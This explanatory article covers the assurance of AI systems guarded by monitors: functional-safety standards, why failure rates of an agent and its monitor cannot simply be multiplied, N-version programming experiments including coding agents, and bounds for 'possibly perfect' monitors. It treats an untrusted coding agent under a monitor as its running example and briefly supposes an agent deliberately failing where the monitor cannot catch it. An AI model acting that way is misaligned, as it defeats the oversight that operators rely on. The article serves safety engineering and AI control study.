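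### What the standards on AI say in late 2026

The main international guidance on AI in safety functions is still a technical report that sets no requirements, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). ISO/IEC states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a non-AI safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. An untrusted model behind a conventional guard is the second case, but using a language model as the monitor puts AI inside the safety function.

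Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, explain how the report classifies AI. Its six usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and can't affect it because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. It also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI with existing functional safety standards, Class II only partly, and Class III not at all with existing techniques.

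An untrusted model could be at level D at best, and only if it can't alter or disable its monitor. A language model monitor that decides by itself whether to block a change would be at A1, and today's large models would be hard to place in Class I. So the trusted monitor would get the more demanding classification.

The report describes three architectures that engineers can combine: switching to a non-AI backup on detecting unsafe conditions, using a supervisor to limit the AI to a safe set of actions, and running several learned components and voting on or combining their outputs. Flehmig and colleagues apply the report to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Their AI predicts how a leak will spread so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional system automatically shuts down refuelling when the hydrogen reaches the concentration at which it could ignite. The AI and the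 shutdown system use the same sensor readings, which would matter a great deal if the designers counted on the AI as a second line of defence. They count only on the shutdown system, so a wrong forecast at worst leads operators to act unnecessarily or miss a chance to act early.

The technical report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements but is not finished. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes requirements on architectures, and engineers should use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three uses of AI as the technical report, including a conventional safety function that guards an AI system. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional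 safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

Carmakers have ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO (2024) intends for use alongside ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole AI system, including its trained models, while ISO 26262 still covers a conventional component that prepares data for the model. ISO 26262 would therefore also apply to a conventional monitor, whereas a learned monitor would need both documents. But engineers get little help on how to divide the requirement. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that they have already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into measurable targets and assigned one to the AI component. The paper argues that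 no such breakdown exists for cars that drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver under others. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) also finds little guidance on how to combine the various automotive standards.

Even an AI component rated QM needs more scrutiny than that rating requires. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception system may mistake a similar road nearby for the motorway and offer the feature there. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates this QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. But the car can still leave its lane and hit another vehicle without any malfunction, so ISO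 21448, which covers such hazards, requires a further assessment of the remaining risk. This QM rating comes from the hazard analysis and not from decomposition, but an untrusted model rated QM(D) also needs more scrutiny, because it can do as much damage as it could before the split if the monitor misses something.

The decomposition rules may change. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) is still the published edition, but ISO has listed it for revision since July 2024.

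### "Safe use of AI" or "safe AI"?

Safety engineers often object that AI developers put their effort in the wrong place. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for safety-critical AI, so developers would have to understand or constrain its inner workings. That requirement rules out many of the most capable models. Yet people usually want AI for something other than safety. In a car, AI can make adaptive cruise control smoother, while a simple rule-based system with lidar or radar prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, it may trigger the collision system too often, which makes the car less reliable but not unsafe. Reliability usually requires much less rigorous assurance than safety.

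Adding AI to an existing control system is easier when the plant already has an independent safety function, like the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers then only have to show that the AI and its monitor can't interfere with that function. It is harder when the old controller was also responsible for safety. The engineers then keep the old controller as a backup and must show that the monitor hands over control before the system becomes unsafe, that the old controller can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works, the AI can even keep learning while it is in use.

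Winther and Fredriksen's paper is about physical systems. They conclude that a monitor that checks the AI's outputs limits how smart the AI can be, because it discards any output it can't recognise as acceptable, including some that are cleverer than a conventional program's. They prefer to watch the state of the physical system and intervene at the last possible moment, which works only if the state changes slowly enough. A company could do something similar with its coding agent by letting a change go live, watching for trouble and reversing the change if needed. That would work for a change that gradually slows a website down, but not for one that publishes customers' passwords.

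In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue more forcefully for the same position. They call the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem" and urge engineers to treat AI as an untrusted black box and to check or guard it from outside. They argue that training a language model to avoid harmful outputs will always be imperfect because the model has huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

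An obvious objection is that a conventional guard can't check most of what people now want AI to do. Ordinary software can easily check some results that are hard to produce. For example, a short program can confirm that an AI-generated school timetable never gives a teacher two classes at once. But no short program can determine whether a change to a large software system opens a security hole. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this objection, and they list programming among the tasks for which it is hard even to specify a correct result. They write that where AI provides a system's main function, checking it will probably involve more AI. They call for research into AI checkers that differ from the systems they check and can be shown to be more reliable.

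This concession weakens their case against trying to make AI safe. If the checker is an AI, someone has to show that it is reliable, and the other half of their argument was that this is very hard for an opaque model. The checker's task may be narrower, which could make it easier to assure, and a less capable model could still be more reliable at one particular kind of check. But developers would have to demonstrate this for their specific monitor.

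The strength of the case for safe use therefore depends on the type of harm. The company can use conventional access controls to stop the coding agent from deleting customer records, whatever the agent proposes. Those controls could, at least in principle, meet a D(D) requirement. The company may have no similar way to stop the agent from introducing security holes. It would make sense to write separate requirements for the two harms and to leave as few as possible to a monitor that must understand code.

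### Could alignment training earn the model partial credit?

Developers put a lot of work into alignment training, which is further training meant to make a model follow their intentions and avoid harm. If this training earned the model even a low grade, the requirement on the monitor would be lower. With the model at A(D), the monitor would need only C(D), and with the model at B(D), the symmetric split would be available. IEC 61508 is stricter, because under its single-step rule the pair could achieve a higher grade than the monitor alone only if the model's grade were at least as high as the monitor's.

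There is a case for giving an untrusted model credit for its alignment training, since software integrity levels already rest on the rigour of development rather than on measured failure rates, and a company can document, review and audit that training. But the standard methods also require engineers to specify what the software should do and check the implementation against that specification. In 2020, Morikawa and Matsubara assessed four techniques for explaining how a learned component works, and none fully supported specification, consistency checks or detailed internal testing. Their own proposal for a documented training process fully covered only one of the activities they considered, quality management, which is roughly what QM(D) already requires.

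Measurement looks more feasible, at least for a modest claim. The company would need only about 3,000 changes in a row without a harmful one to support a claim that at most 1 change in 1,000 is harmful. This evidence would apply to the kind of work tested, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, which nobody can assume of an untrusted model. Morikawa and Matsubara also discuss credit for a long record of safe use. Under IEC 61508, the software must stay exactly the same and have a history of, for example, a year or more. A developer who retrains a model every few months would never build up such a record.

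Alignment training can make the pair safer even if it earns no credit, because a model that proposes fewer harmful changes gives the monitor fewer chances to miss one. How much it helps depends on which harmful changes it prevents. In the original example, the agent produced 1,000 harmful changes in a million, and the monitor missed 10. Suppose better training prevents 900 of the 1,000, all of them obvious ones that the monitor would have caught. The agent now produces a tenth as many harmful changes, but the same 10 still reach customers, and the monitor's miss rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

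## Why can the two failure rates not simply be multiplied?

In the training example above, the agent produced harmful changes a tenth as often, but just as many reached customers. The calculation 1/1,000 × 1/100 cannot account for this result, because the monitor's miss rate depends on which harmful changes it receives and the calculation treats that rate as fixed.

Probability theory has an exact version of the calculation, called the chain rule:

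P(harmful change gets through) = P(agent makes a harmful change) × P(monitor misses it, given that the agent made it)

This is true whatever the two components have in common. In the training example, the first factor fell tenfold and the second rose tenfold, so their product did not change. The mistake is to set the second factor to a miss rate measured on other harmful changes.

The monitor's miss rate in a test may differ from its miss rate on the agent's own harmful changes, which is the rate to multiply by. The company's security staff might write 1,000 harmful changes and find that the monitor misses 10. But the staff would probably plant familiar kinds of security hole, whereas the agent might do harm mainly when it misreads an obscure part of the code, which the monitor may misread too. The monitor might then miss half of the agent's harmful changes. It might also do better than in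 the test, if the agent's mistakes are cruder than the holes the staff planted.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, discuss self-driving cars in which a neural network drives and a separate monitor brakes to prevent a collision. They argue that how often the monitor fails to avert danger depends on the network it watches. They therefore call it an "illusory" solution to measure that rate separately from how often the network gets into danger and then multiply the two. In their simulations, improving the network could make the monitor less effective.

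The company could measure the right factor, the monitor's miss rate on this agent's harmful changes, but it would need about 300 such changes from the agent itself. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 opportunities takes about 300,000 opportunities to produce that many, which is as much testing as the company would need to check the pair directly. Splitting the requirement reduced the testing a hundredfold only because the harmful changes came from a source other than the agent.

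### Adding correlation to the formula

A more general formula shows how far the product can be from the true rate of joint failure. For each opportunity, let A be 1 if the agent makes a harmful change and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the monitor would let a harmful change through and 0 otherwise. (This is a simplification, since the monitor's verdict also depends on the exact change.) The averages of A and B are the two failure rates, p₁ and p₂. Harm gets through when A and B are both 1, so the rate of joint failure is the average of A × B.

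The covariance of A and B is, by definition, the average of A × B minus the product of the two averages. Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(A, B)

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give this equation for two programs whose behaviour on every input is known. The product is right only when the covariance is zero. To get a correlation, ρ, one divides the covariance by the standard deviations of A and B. Something that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so:

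P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

For the agent and its monitor, p₁p₂ is 0.00001, and the product of the two square roots is about 0.00314. If ρ is 0.25, the probability that both fail is about 0.0008, roughly 80 times p₁p₂.

| Correlation ρ | Harmful changes that get through, per million opportunities | Share of the agent's harmful changes that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% |
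| 0.003 | 19 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 41 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 324 | 32% |
| 0.25 | 796 | 80% |
| 0.315 (maximum) | 1,000 | 100% |

In this example, a correlation of 0.25 brings the joint failure rate most of the way to its worst case, even though 0.25 sounds weak. Two components can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the joint rate can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), which is 1 in 1,000 here. At that limit, the monitor misses every harmful change the agent makes. The correlation is still only 0.315, because in each million opportunities there are another 9,000 where the monitor would have missed a harmful change but the agent didn't make one.

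At the other end of the table, a correlation of 0.003 nearly doubles the harm. The company would need hundreds of thousands of test cases to tell a correlation that small from zero.

### Rare failures make correlation matter more

If both components have the same failure rate, p, the formula becomes p² + ρp(1−p). As p gets smaller, the first term shrinks with the square of p, but the second shrinks only in proportion to p. With ρ at 0.25, two components that each fail 1 time in 10 fail together about 3 times as often as they would if the two rates could simply be multiplied. The ratio rises to about 26 if each fails 1 time in 100, and to about 251 if each fails 1 time in 1,000.

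So if engineers make both components ten times more reliable and the correlation stays the same, the pair becomes only about ten times more reliable, not the hundred times they would expect from multiplying the failure rates. Multiplication is therefore least trustworthy for the strictest requirements, where people most want to use it.

The correlation between the models' errors may also differ between testing and everyday use. For example, two models might answer every easy question correctly and each get half of the hard ones wrong, independently and at random. In a test where 60% of the questions are hard, each model has an error rate of 30%, and the correlation is 0.29. In everyday use, where 1 question in 500 is hard, each has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and the correlation is 0.50. The same models therefore fail together at 1.7 times the product of their error rates in the test, and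 at 500 times the product in everyday use.

The correlation can also fall as errors become rarer, if the remaining errors are specific to each model. Researchers usually measure correlations between language models on tests with many errors, so their figures can't simply be used in the formula for rare errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture the dependence, because the chance of a shared error probably varies from input to input.

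There is some evidence that testing leaves behind the failures that components are most likely to share. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment with three versions of a reactor protection program. The versions shared a specification, which was the source of only 12 of the 104 faults that the developers found, but 10 of the 18 that were left after acceptance testing.

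### Why separately built programs fail together

Most of the theory comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Early advocates hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee explained why multiplying failure rates can give the wrong answer, and one of their illustrations uses coins. Each of two coins lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying gives a 0.25 probability of two tails. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 0.26. It is higher because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither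 coin affects the other.

For software, the conditions are the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that would get it wrong. On any particular input, two programs picked at random fail independently, each with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives:

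P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood and colleagues work through a small example with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Share of programs that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
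| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of occasions. Multiplying the rates for two programs predicts that both will fail on about 0.003% of occasions, but the true figure is 0.37%, which is 110 times higher. If the first program has just failed, the input must be one of the four that cause failures, and the chance that the second program also fails is 64%. A third program would help very little, because it would fail on about 65% of the occasions when the first two both fail. A company that adds a second monitor of the same kind to fix a weak one would face the same problem.

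Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much majority voting improves reliability. They assumed a population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and that on about 99% of inputs every program is right. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one. Under the assumed spread of difficulty, they were about 100 times as reliable. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

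This theory assumes that everyone finds the same inputs difficult. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for each input. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between two programs' failures can be negative, in which case multiplying their failure rates overestimates how often they fail together. Suppose half of all inputs are type 1 and half are type 2. Programs built with method A fail on 2% of type 1 inputs and never on type 2, while programs built with method B fail on 2% of type 2 inputs and never on type 1. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs, so multiplying the rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the actual rate is zero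 because the two programs never fail on the same type of input.

For the coding agent, θ_A would be the chance that it makes a harmful change on a given task, and θ_B the chance that the monitor would miss a harmful change on that task. If old, badly documented code makes both failures more likely, the covariance is positive. It might be negative if the agent makes harmful changes mostly on long, tedious tasks whose individual changes are easy to check.

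Bishop reports that negative dependence has occurred in practice. In a follow-up to a project on reactor protection software, researchers switched individual faults on and off to measure how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs did this much less often than they would have if their failures were independent. In those pairs, one program's fault always produced a 1 when the correct answer was 0, and the other's always produced a 0 when the correct answer was 1, so whenever one program was wrong, the other was right.

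Such a pair is much easier to find after the fact than to count on in advance. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They do expect different methods to do better than one method used twice, provided the methods are equally good. But if the second method is much worse than the first, its programs may fail so often that the diverse pair is less reliable than two programs built with the first method. A company that picks an unusual monitor for diversity takes the same risk.

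So if two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, it doesn't follow that the system fails once in a million. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) repeats this warning, but also proves that a different product is a safe bound when one channel is so simple that it may be perfect.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is by Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project.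 Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

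However, at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 Shape of Code blog post. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Having programmers who lived and studied 3,000 miles apart did not seem to prevent shared faults, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

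One of the shared faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Because their algorithms differed, one program failed 231 times from this fault and another only 37 times, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. For this fault, the joint failure rate was therefore at its upper limit, min(p₁, p₂), even though the correlation between the failures was only about 0.4. The worse program gave no protection against the failures of the better one.

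Knight and Leveson don't think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation too. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily than the subtle misconceptions that many programmers share.

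### Was the experiment fair?

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process with too little testing, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that more rigorous experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found very few identical faults.

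Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, a much lower rate than the UCLA group had published for its own programs. They also point out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA study had not published the analysis needed to detect this. Its specification was 64 pages long and set out the algorithms in detail, so programmers had less freedom to produce diverse programs than they did with the six-page specification in the 1986 experiment.

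Their strongest evidence is a replication. A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA, with one of the critics among its members, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

The critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with tighter specifications and much more thorough testing, in which no specification faults survived and far fewer programs shared a fault. Three programs voting together were on average about 13 times as reliable as one, compared with about 4 times in the NASA experiment, where many programs contained nearly identical mistakes. Careful development therefore makes failures less dependent, but even in the later experiment some groups of three contained similar faults and gained little from voting.

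Bishop also raises a better objection to the 1986 experiment, that the problem itself may have exaggerated the effect. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten conditions is true. A program that gets one condition wrong will usually still sound the alarm correctly, because one of the other nine is true. Its mistake shows only when the other nine are false. An unrelated mistake in a second program shows on the same occasions, so the two programs appear to fail together even if their internal errors are independent. If the alarm should stay silent 1 time in 10, joint failures are about ten times as common as the product predicts.

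The anti-missile problem contains many "any of these" conditions, which can mask errors. Bishop estimates that they could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as common as multiplying the failure rates predicts, and calls the problem "something of a 'worst case'". This masking would explain much of the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson observed. Multiplying the rates would still underestimate joint failures, because a system that masks errors in this way does fail at the higher rate.

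### The same test with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 27-program experiment with AI in place of the students. Five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, received the original specification and ran 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

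| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | 115 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their failures were again not independent. Coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with 10 times in 1986, but the comparison is misleading because one of the 48 programs inflates the prediction. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others put together, so it would overlap with others by chance, and it accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 coincident failures predicted. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues calculate that independence would produce about 5 coincident failures, and they found 419.

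The number 419 recurs throughout the results because many programs contained the same mistake. Two of the conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the first circle is far larger than the second.

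Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. This fits some of them, such as a disagreement over how to compare angles that are almost exactly at a threshold, but the circle mistake looks more like bad geometry. Whatever its cause, many different models made that mistake, so the inputs that trigger it are difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

Changing the agent or the programming language helped a little. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, and these 21 form 210 pairs. The table gives the share of these pairs in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

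| Pairs of programs that failed | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 65% |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 55% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% |

More than half of the pairs of programs from different agent systems still failed identically, even though those systems usually used different models, often from different companies. The experiment did not isolate the effect of changing only the model. Failures had no positive correlation in about a third of the pairs from different systems, compared with an eighth of the pairs from the same system. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI Codex ever failed, so choosing a better developer would have improved reliability more than mixing developers.

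Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as the best support so far for using N-version programming with coding agents in practice.

The single worst program accounts for more than half of the average of 387, which would be about 173 without it. Voting handles one bad program, because the other two outvote it, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. About 68% of the groups never failed, and almost all of the rest failed on the same 419 inputs, which is roughly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs had made the circle mistake. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the average group would have failed about once in three million inputs, but it actually failed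 about 400 times as often.

The experiment used only one problem, which Bishop considered close to a worst case, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. But it is direct evidence that AI systems from different companies, working separately, can arrive at the same wrong answer.

### How much does diversity help?

In all these experiments, redundancy made the average system more reliable. Three voting programs were about 3 times as reliable as one in the 2026 experiment, 4 times in the NASA experiment and 13 times in the flight-control experiment. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate fell from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, an improvement of about 17 times. IEC 61508 gives a redundant pair credit for one extra grade, which corresponds to a tenfold lower failure rate. This tenfold credit is much closer to these results than multiplying the failure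 rates is, though that may be a coincidence.

A monitor checks the agent's work instead of doing the same task itself, and its only dangerous error is to approve something harmful. Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, note that such asymmetric designs, in which a primary part does the computation and a secondary part supports it, are the most popular defence against design faults. The difference in roles is a reason to hope that failures will be less correlated, because the mistakes that lead an agent to write a bad change need not be those that lead a monitor to approve it. But Littlewood and colleagues argue that the main question is the same for monitors as for multiple versions, namely how likely the defence is to fail on the failures it is meant to catch. Different roles don't settle this, because both components may still be more likely to fail in the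 same situations.

The averages don't apply to any particular system either. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the groups of three in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A company has one agent and one monitor, and it can't learn in advance from the theory or the experiments how correlated their failures will be. The monitor is still worth having, because even at a correlation of 0.25 it would stop about 200 of every 1,000 harmful changes. But a company that had multiplied its two rates and promised at most 1 harmful change in 100,000 opportunities would let through about 1 in 1,250.

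## Can the monitor be assured separately from the model it watches?

A company would save most of its testing if it could assure its monitor once and keep it while replacing the model it watches with newer versions. It can do this if the monitor is simple enough that it may never miss the harm in question. Any other monitor's miss rate depends partly on the model it watches, so the rate may change when the company replaces that model.

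### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Littlewood and Rushby's argument for separate assurance goes back to the early 1990s, when one of them helped to assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system is software, with about 100,000 lines of code. It does much more than shut the reactor down, including testing its own hardware. Nobody thought so much code could plausibly be free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less, and is simple enough that its designers may have got it completely right.

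Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails dangerously because of a design fault, however long it runs. It need not match its specification exactly, since some departures are harmless, and matching is not enough if the specification leaves out a danger. No assessor can be certain that a channel is perfect, but one who has studied the design, the proofs and the test results may be able to give a probability that it is not. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

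### From "B fails" to "B is imperfect"

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. On any demand, A either works or fails, and B either is perfect or is not:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | safe | safe |
| A fails | safe | possibly unsafe |

Of the four combinations, only the one in which A fails and B is imperfect can lead to an accident. B might still work on that demand, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

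"A fails" and "B fails" are usually not independent, because a difficult demand can defeat both channels, which is why the earlier formula needed a covariance term. "B is imperfect" is a different kind of event, because it doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Either B has a dangerous fault somewhere or it doesn't, and that was settled when the engineers finished building it. If today's demand defeats A, this has no bearing on whether B has a fault. (The reasoning would break down if A could deliberately fail in the situations that B can't handle.) So the two probabilities can be multiplied:

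P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. We can think of p_B as the share of designs with at least one dangerous fault, among all the designs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem.

If p_A is 1/1,000 and p_B is 1/100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The coding agent example used the same numbers, but there the 1/100 was a miss rate, so some harmful changes were sure to get through. Here it means that there is a 99% chance that the monitor never lets a harmful change through, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw, which might be bad enough to make it useless. The company would therefore probably see no failures, but if the monitor had such a flaw, the company might see one in every 1,000 opportunities.

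### Faults common to both channels

An assessor does not know the true values of p_A and p_B and has to rely on beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system has to do and that B rests on the same misunderstanding.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability, C, that the two channels have a fault in common. They assume that such a fault would make the system certain to fail. If P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the two channels, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B. Since C is small, this is approximately:

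P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

They think that C could be as low as 10⁻⁷ for a system like this, because the channels share very little equipment. But British nuclear safety guidance recommends never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, and they adopt that figure to be cautious. With 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

This is one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of that rate comes from C, and improving either channel would not reduce that half. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

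For the company with the coding agent, 2 × 10⁻⁵ is twice the limit. Suppose its monitor is a short program that refuses any command to delete records from a list of protected tables, and the agent uses the same list to decide what it may delete. If a table is missing from the list, the agent might delete that table's records and the monitor will allow it. Verifying the program would not catch this error, so the company also has to check the list.

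Assessors can avoid estimating C if they accept an even more cautious result. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives bounds that hold however the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are connected. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one such result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

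### Channels that are almost perfect

A claim of perfection is hard to support by testing, because a channel that fails extremely rarely would also be likely to complete a long run without failures. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (2017), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues summarise their earlier finding that even an endless run of successful tests may not increase confidence in perfection if the assessor makes only weak assumptions beforehand.

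They therefore introduce the "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails on at most a tiny share, ε, of demands. The assessor chooses ε so that the channel will probably never fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has 100 demands in total, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives it about a 99% chance of never failing. The bound is then:

P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

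Here p_B is the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. If ε is zero, this is the original bound.

Testing can now increase the assessor's confidence, but it may take a very long time. Zhao and colleagues give an example loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 6 of the 27 student programs never failed. They set ε at one in a million. The upper bound on p_B is 78% after one successful test, still 74% after 100,000, and about 0.01% after 10 million.

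A quasi-perfect monitor's miss rate may also depend on which agent it watches. At Sizewell B, the demands come from the reactor, so they would stay the same if engineers replaced the primary system. But the harmful changes a monitor has to catch come from the agent. A perfect monitor catches them all, whichever agent makes them, but a quasi-perfect monitor that misses almost none of one agent's harmful changes might miss many of the next agent's.

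### False alarms need their own claim

A monitor that blocks everything never misses a harmful change, but it is useless. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess false alarms separately, with their own probability of imperfection. They consider an arrangement in which one channel does all the work and the other can only raise an alarm, as in the AI pair. The bounds are:

rate of missed dangers ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

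rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B × P_B2

M₁ and M₂ cover equipment that the two channels share, such as sensors. F_A is how often the working channel does something dangerous, and F_B is how often the monitor would raise false alarms if it were imperfect at avoiding them. P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching dangers, and P_B2 is the probability that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms.

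Even a modest P_B1 of 10⁻³ greatly reduces the rate of missed dangers, because dangerous behaviour is already rare. The working channel's good record does not limit false alarms, which can happen at any time. If false alarms have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that F_B is low.

Aircraft guidelines already recommend a similar arrangement. A system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, can consist of a Level C working channel and a Level A monitor. This resembles the asymmetric split in ISO 26262. Littlewood and Rushby see their bounds as a way to formally justify such rules.

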